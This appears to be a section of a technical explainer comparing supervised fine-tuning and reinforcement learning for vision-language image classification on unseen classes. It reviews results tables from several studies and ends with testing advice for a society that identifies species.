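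Reinforcement learning lets the model answer first and then scores the answer. The usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works as follows:

1. Sample a group of $G$ answers to the same question.
2. Give each answer a reward $r_i$, such as 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise.
3. Compute each answer's advantage, $A_i=(r_i-\text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, within the group.
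4. Make answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

If two of eight answers are correct, their advantages are about +1.7 and those of the other six about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that photograph. This is a serious limit for classes absent from pretraining, because a model is unlikely to write a species name it was never trained on, and so unlikely to receive the reward. Putting the name on the list helps because the model can then pick it by chance.

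### Six document types removed from training

In *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, Jungo and Fischer (2025) compared the two kinds of training on scanned documents of 16 types. They adapted the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision on 1,000 images of ten types, including letters, budgets and memos. They left out six types chosen at random: emails, handwritten documents, news articles, invoices, presentations and questionnaires. They trained the language model with low-rank updates and left the image encoder unchanged. The reinforcement learning also rewarded the model for writing out its reasoning before the answer.

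Every training question listed the same ten names. At test time, the question listed those ten, the six absent ones, or all sixteen. The first two rows show reference models trained on all the types.

| Training | Names in the question | Adapted-class images | Absent-class images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all 16 types | 16 | 87.50 | 80.73 | 85.62 |
| Reinforcement, all 16 types | 16 | 80.36 | 74.48 | 77.50 |
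| Supervised | 10 adapted | 89.29 | 0.00 | 56.25 |
| Supervised | 6 absent | 76.79 | 43.23 | 61.87 |
| Supervised | 16 | 89.29 | 18.23 | 63.13 |
| Reinforcement | 10 adapted | 90.18 | 0.00 | 55.00 |
| Reinforcement | 6 absent | 9.82 | 78.65 | 32.50 |
| Reinforcement | 16 | 88.40 | 58.33 | 78.75 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 10 adapted | 88.39 | 0.00 | 55.00 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 6 absent | 54.46 | 48.44 | 53.75 |
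| Supervised, then reinforcement | 16 | 91.07 | 33.85 | 66.87 |

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning were about equally accurate on the adapted classes. On the absent classes, with all sixteen class names listed, reinforcement learning scored 58.33% and supervised fine-tuning scored 18.23%.

The supervised model's 76.79% in the fourth row is a sign of failure. The pictures showed adapted classes, but the question offered only the six absent ones, so a model that followed the instruction would score zero. The supervised model mostly wrote the familiar, unlisted name, and used a listed name in less than 2% of cases. The reinforcement learning model wrote the unlisted name far less often, in 9.82% of cases.

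Jungo and Fischer let the model write freely, so its 43.23% accuracy for absent classes, unlike CLIP's restricted accuracy, also reflects errors such as answering "letter" for an email when "letter" isn't on the list. Its accuracy might have been much higher if it had been allowed to write only listed names.

Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning repaired only part of the damage. The model began to invent labels such as "appendix" and "scientific journal article".

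The percentages for all images are consistent with a test set of only 160. The dataset has the same number of images of each type, so about 60 of those would come from absent classes. Each absent-class accuracy would then be uncertain by about six percentage points, which is small compared with the differences of 35 and 40 points. A bigger weakness is that the study doesn't report the model's accuracy before adaptation. Reinforcement learning clearly gave higher accuracy on absent classes than supervised fine-tuning, but it may have raised or lowered the model's original accuracy on them.

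Reinforcement learning was also less stable. When trained on all sixteen types, the model scored slightly lower overall (77.50%) than when trained on ten (78.75%), and it sometimes gave the answer before the reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning transferred better from images to text extracted from the same documents, scoring 60.62% against 52.50% for reinforcement learning.

### Absent classes in eleven datasets

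Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not To Think*, ran a larger comparison that includes the unadapted model. They trained all the weights of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on four images per adapted class in the 11 datasets of the base-to-new protocol. One version of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for writing out its reasoning and then the correct label. The other told it to answer directly and rewarded only an exact match. The table gives accuracy on absent classes.

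| Dataset | Unadapted | Supervised | Reinforcement, with reasoning | Reinforcement, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.90 | 47.78 | 90.01 | 90.66 |
| Caltech101 | 92.90 | 93.01 | 95.20 | 95.63 |
| DTD | 61.34 | 71.41 | 67.82 | 70.37 |
| EuroSAT | 63.54 | 77.87 | 69.33 | 74.13 |
| Food101 | 80.42 | 77.82 | 87.56 | 88.93 |
| Flowers102 | 60.99 | 94.95 | 74.97 | 76.73 |
| OxfordPets | 91.79 | 86.28 | 94.49 | 95.50 |
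| StanfordCars | 33.15 | 69.68 | 75.74 | 87.04 |
| SUN397 | 65.80 | 37.80 | 82.52 | 84.14 |
| UCF101 | 64.62 | 63.93 | 74.95 | 79.18 |
| FGVCAircraft | 39.47 | 57.53 | 58.07 | 58.31 |
| Average | 66.27 | 70.73 | 79.15 | 81.88 |

Both versions of reinforcement learning beat the unadapted model on all 11 datasets. Supervised fine-tuning beat it on six, and did best of all on textures, satellite images and flowers.

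Much of the average difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning comes from ImageNet and SUN397, where supervised fine-tuning failed even on the classes it was trained on. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy on those classes from 61.56% to 27.78%. Li and colleagues suspect that the very long lists in those questions caused the failure. Without the two datasets, absent-class accuracy averages 76.9% for supervised fine-tuning, 77.6% for reinforcement learning with reasoning and 80.6% for reinforcement learning with direct answers. Reinforcement learning therefore has a modest advantage when supervised fine-tuning works.

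Supervised fine-tuning did much less harm here than in the document study, possibly because the lists of class names varied. Each question on the larger datasets used a sample of up to 100 names, so a model couldn't rely on seeing the same options every time. But the studies also differ in model, method and number of images, and nobody has varied the lists alone. The sampling also means that the scores aren't comparable with CLIP's on the same datasets.

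The gain on cars, from 33.15% to 87.04%, is too large to come from new knowledge about cars, since the model was fine-tuned on four pictures each of other car models. It more likely learned to answer with a complete name from the list, which the scoring requires. *Fine-R1* (He, Geng and Peng, 2026) supports this explanation with results from its own model, whose visual features and knowledge of the classes changed little in training although its answers improved.

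A model trained on one dataset usually improved on the others too, even when their class names were entirely different. But training on satellite images, for example, could lower accuracy on pets.

Writing out the reasoning mostly added training time. On ImageNet, supervised fine-tuning took 35 minutes, reinforcement learning with direct answers took 94, and reinforcement learning with reasoning took 1,587. In the document study, suppressing the reasoning at test time lowered accuracy on absent classes from 78.65% to 58.33%, but the model also failed to answer in a usable format in about a third of cases.

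Reasoning may be more useful if the model first learns a good way to reason. *Fine-R1* starts with supervised training on 404 written examples that describe the picture, propose candidate species and compare them. It then uses reinforcement learning with pairs of similar-looking classes. He and colleagues report gains on absent classes of 15.59 points over supervised fine-tuning and about 10 points over both of Li and colleagues' methods. However, a larger model wrote the examples, so some of the gain may come from that model. *Fine-R1* also shows that supervised training before reinforcement learning need not be harmful when it teaches a procedure instead of a fixed set of labels.

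### Correct answers that are too general

Answers are harder to score when the model isn't given a list of class names. If the label is "herring gull", the answers "*Larus argentatus*", "gull" and "bird" are all true, but an exact comparison rejects all three. Li and colleagues excluded cars from their test without a list because the labels include the year of manufacture. On the five datasets they kept, the direct-answer model averaged 74.40% on its adapted classes, compared with 91.86% when it had a list. The difference includes both real errors and true answers that didn't match the label. Matching each answer to the nearest class name gives credit for synonyms, but it also turns "gull" into one particular species, which may be right by chance.

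*Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to sort answers into six categories: wrong, abstention, generic ("dog" for a samoyed), less specific than the label ("warbler" for a golden-winged warbler), as specific as the label, and more specific. Correctness is the share of answers that aren't wrong. Specificity is the average score of those answers, where an abstention scores 0.25, a generic answer 0.5, a less specific answer 0.75, and an answer in either of the last two categories 1. A model that answered "bird" to every photograph of a bird would therefore have a correctness of 1 and a specificity of 0.5.

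One study fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 3,000 photographs of birds and tested it on other subjects, so every test class was absent from the adaptation data.

| Model | Flowers, food and pets: correctness | Specificity | Cars and aircraft: correctness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.846 | 0.742 | 0.919 | 0.555 |
| Unadapted, told to be specific | 0.832 | 0.816 | 0.890 | 0.652 |
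| Supervised | 0.807 | 0.935 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| Reinforcement, specific answers only | 0.785 | 0.875 | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| Reinforcement, adaptive reward (SpeciaRL) | 0.848 | 0.920 | 0.855 | 0.818 |
| Unadapted, best of 64 answers | 0.984 | 0.889 | 0.998 | 0.770 |

The method in the last row needs the true label to pick the best of 64 answers, so it can't be used in practice. Its result shows that the model could often write a better name than it usually did, though with 64 attempts, some of those names may be lucky guesses.

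Rewarding only specific answers encourages guessing, because a wrong name is penalized no more than a vague one. SpeciaRL sets the standard separately for each photograph. It samples ten answers, finds the best category among them and rewards every answer that is at least that good. If the best answer for a photograph of a herring gull is "gull", "gull" earns the reward and "bird" doesn't, but "bird" earns it if no correct answer is more specific.

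On flowers, food and pets, SpeciaRL made answers more specific without increasing errors, but on cars and aircraft, wrong answers rose from 8.1% to 14.5%. Its adaptive standard also adds little to a simpler rule. A fixed reward of 1 for specific answers, 0.75 for less specific ones and 0.5 for generic ones gave a harmonic mean of 0.878 on flowers, food and pets, compared with 0.883 for SpeciaRL, and led to fewer errors (12.6% against 15.2%). Most of the benefit seems to come from giving some credit to answers that are true but vague.

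After training, SpeciaRL almost never abstained. That would be a drawback for the society when a rare petrel turns up, since "unknown seabird" is more useful than a confident wrong name.

### Parallels with CLIP

Both kinds of model are biased towards adapted names. But CLIP can return only the names on its list, including any vague ones, while a model that writes text can also give a vague answer or a name that isn't listed. Adding a constant to the absent classes' logits has no direct equivalent for freely written text. The society could instead compute $p(y\mid x,q)$ for each listed name and correct those scores, although it would need to account for differences in name length.

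The gains on absent classes are also much larger than those from prompt learning for CLIP, where the better methods gain a few points at most. But CLIP had already learned to match pictures with names in pretraining, while the unadapted Qwen2-VL often failed to use names it could recognise.

These fine-tuning experiments used models with 2 to 11 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. GPT-6's low scores in the microscopy trial by Ruan and colleagues suggest that size alone doesn't guarantee success on specialised classes.

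Before fine-tuning any such model, the society should test it on the held-out finches with and without a list of species names, and count unlisted names and vague answers separately from wrong ones. The test should include a few species described after the model's training data ended, if the society can find photographs of them. During training, the society should vary the listed names and their order between questions. It should then repeat the test with a list that omits the correct species. If the model still writes a familiar name that isn't on the list, it has stopped using the list.
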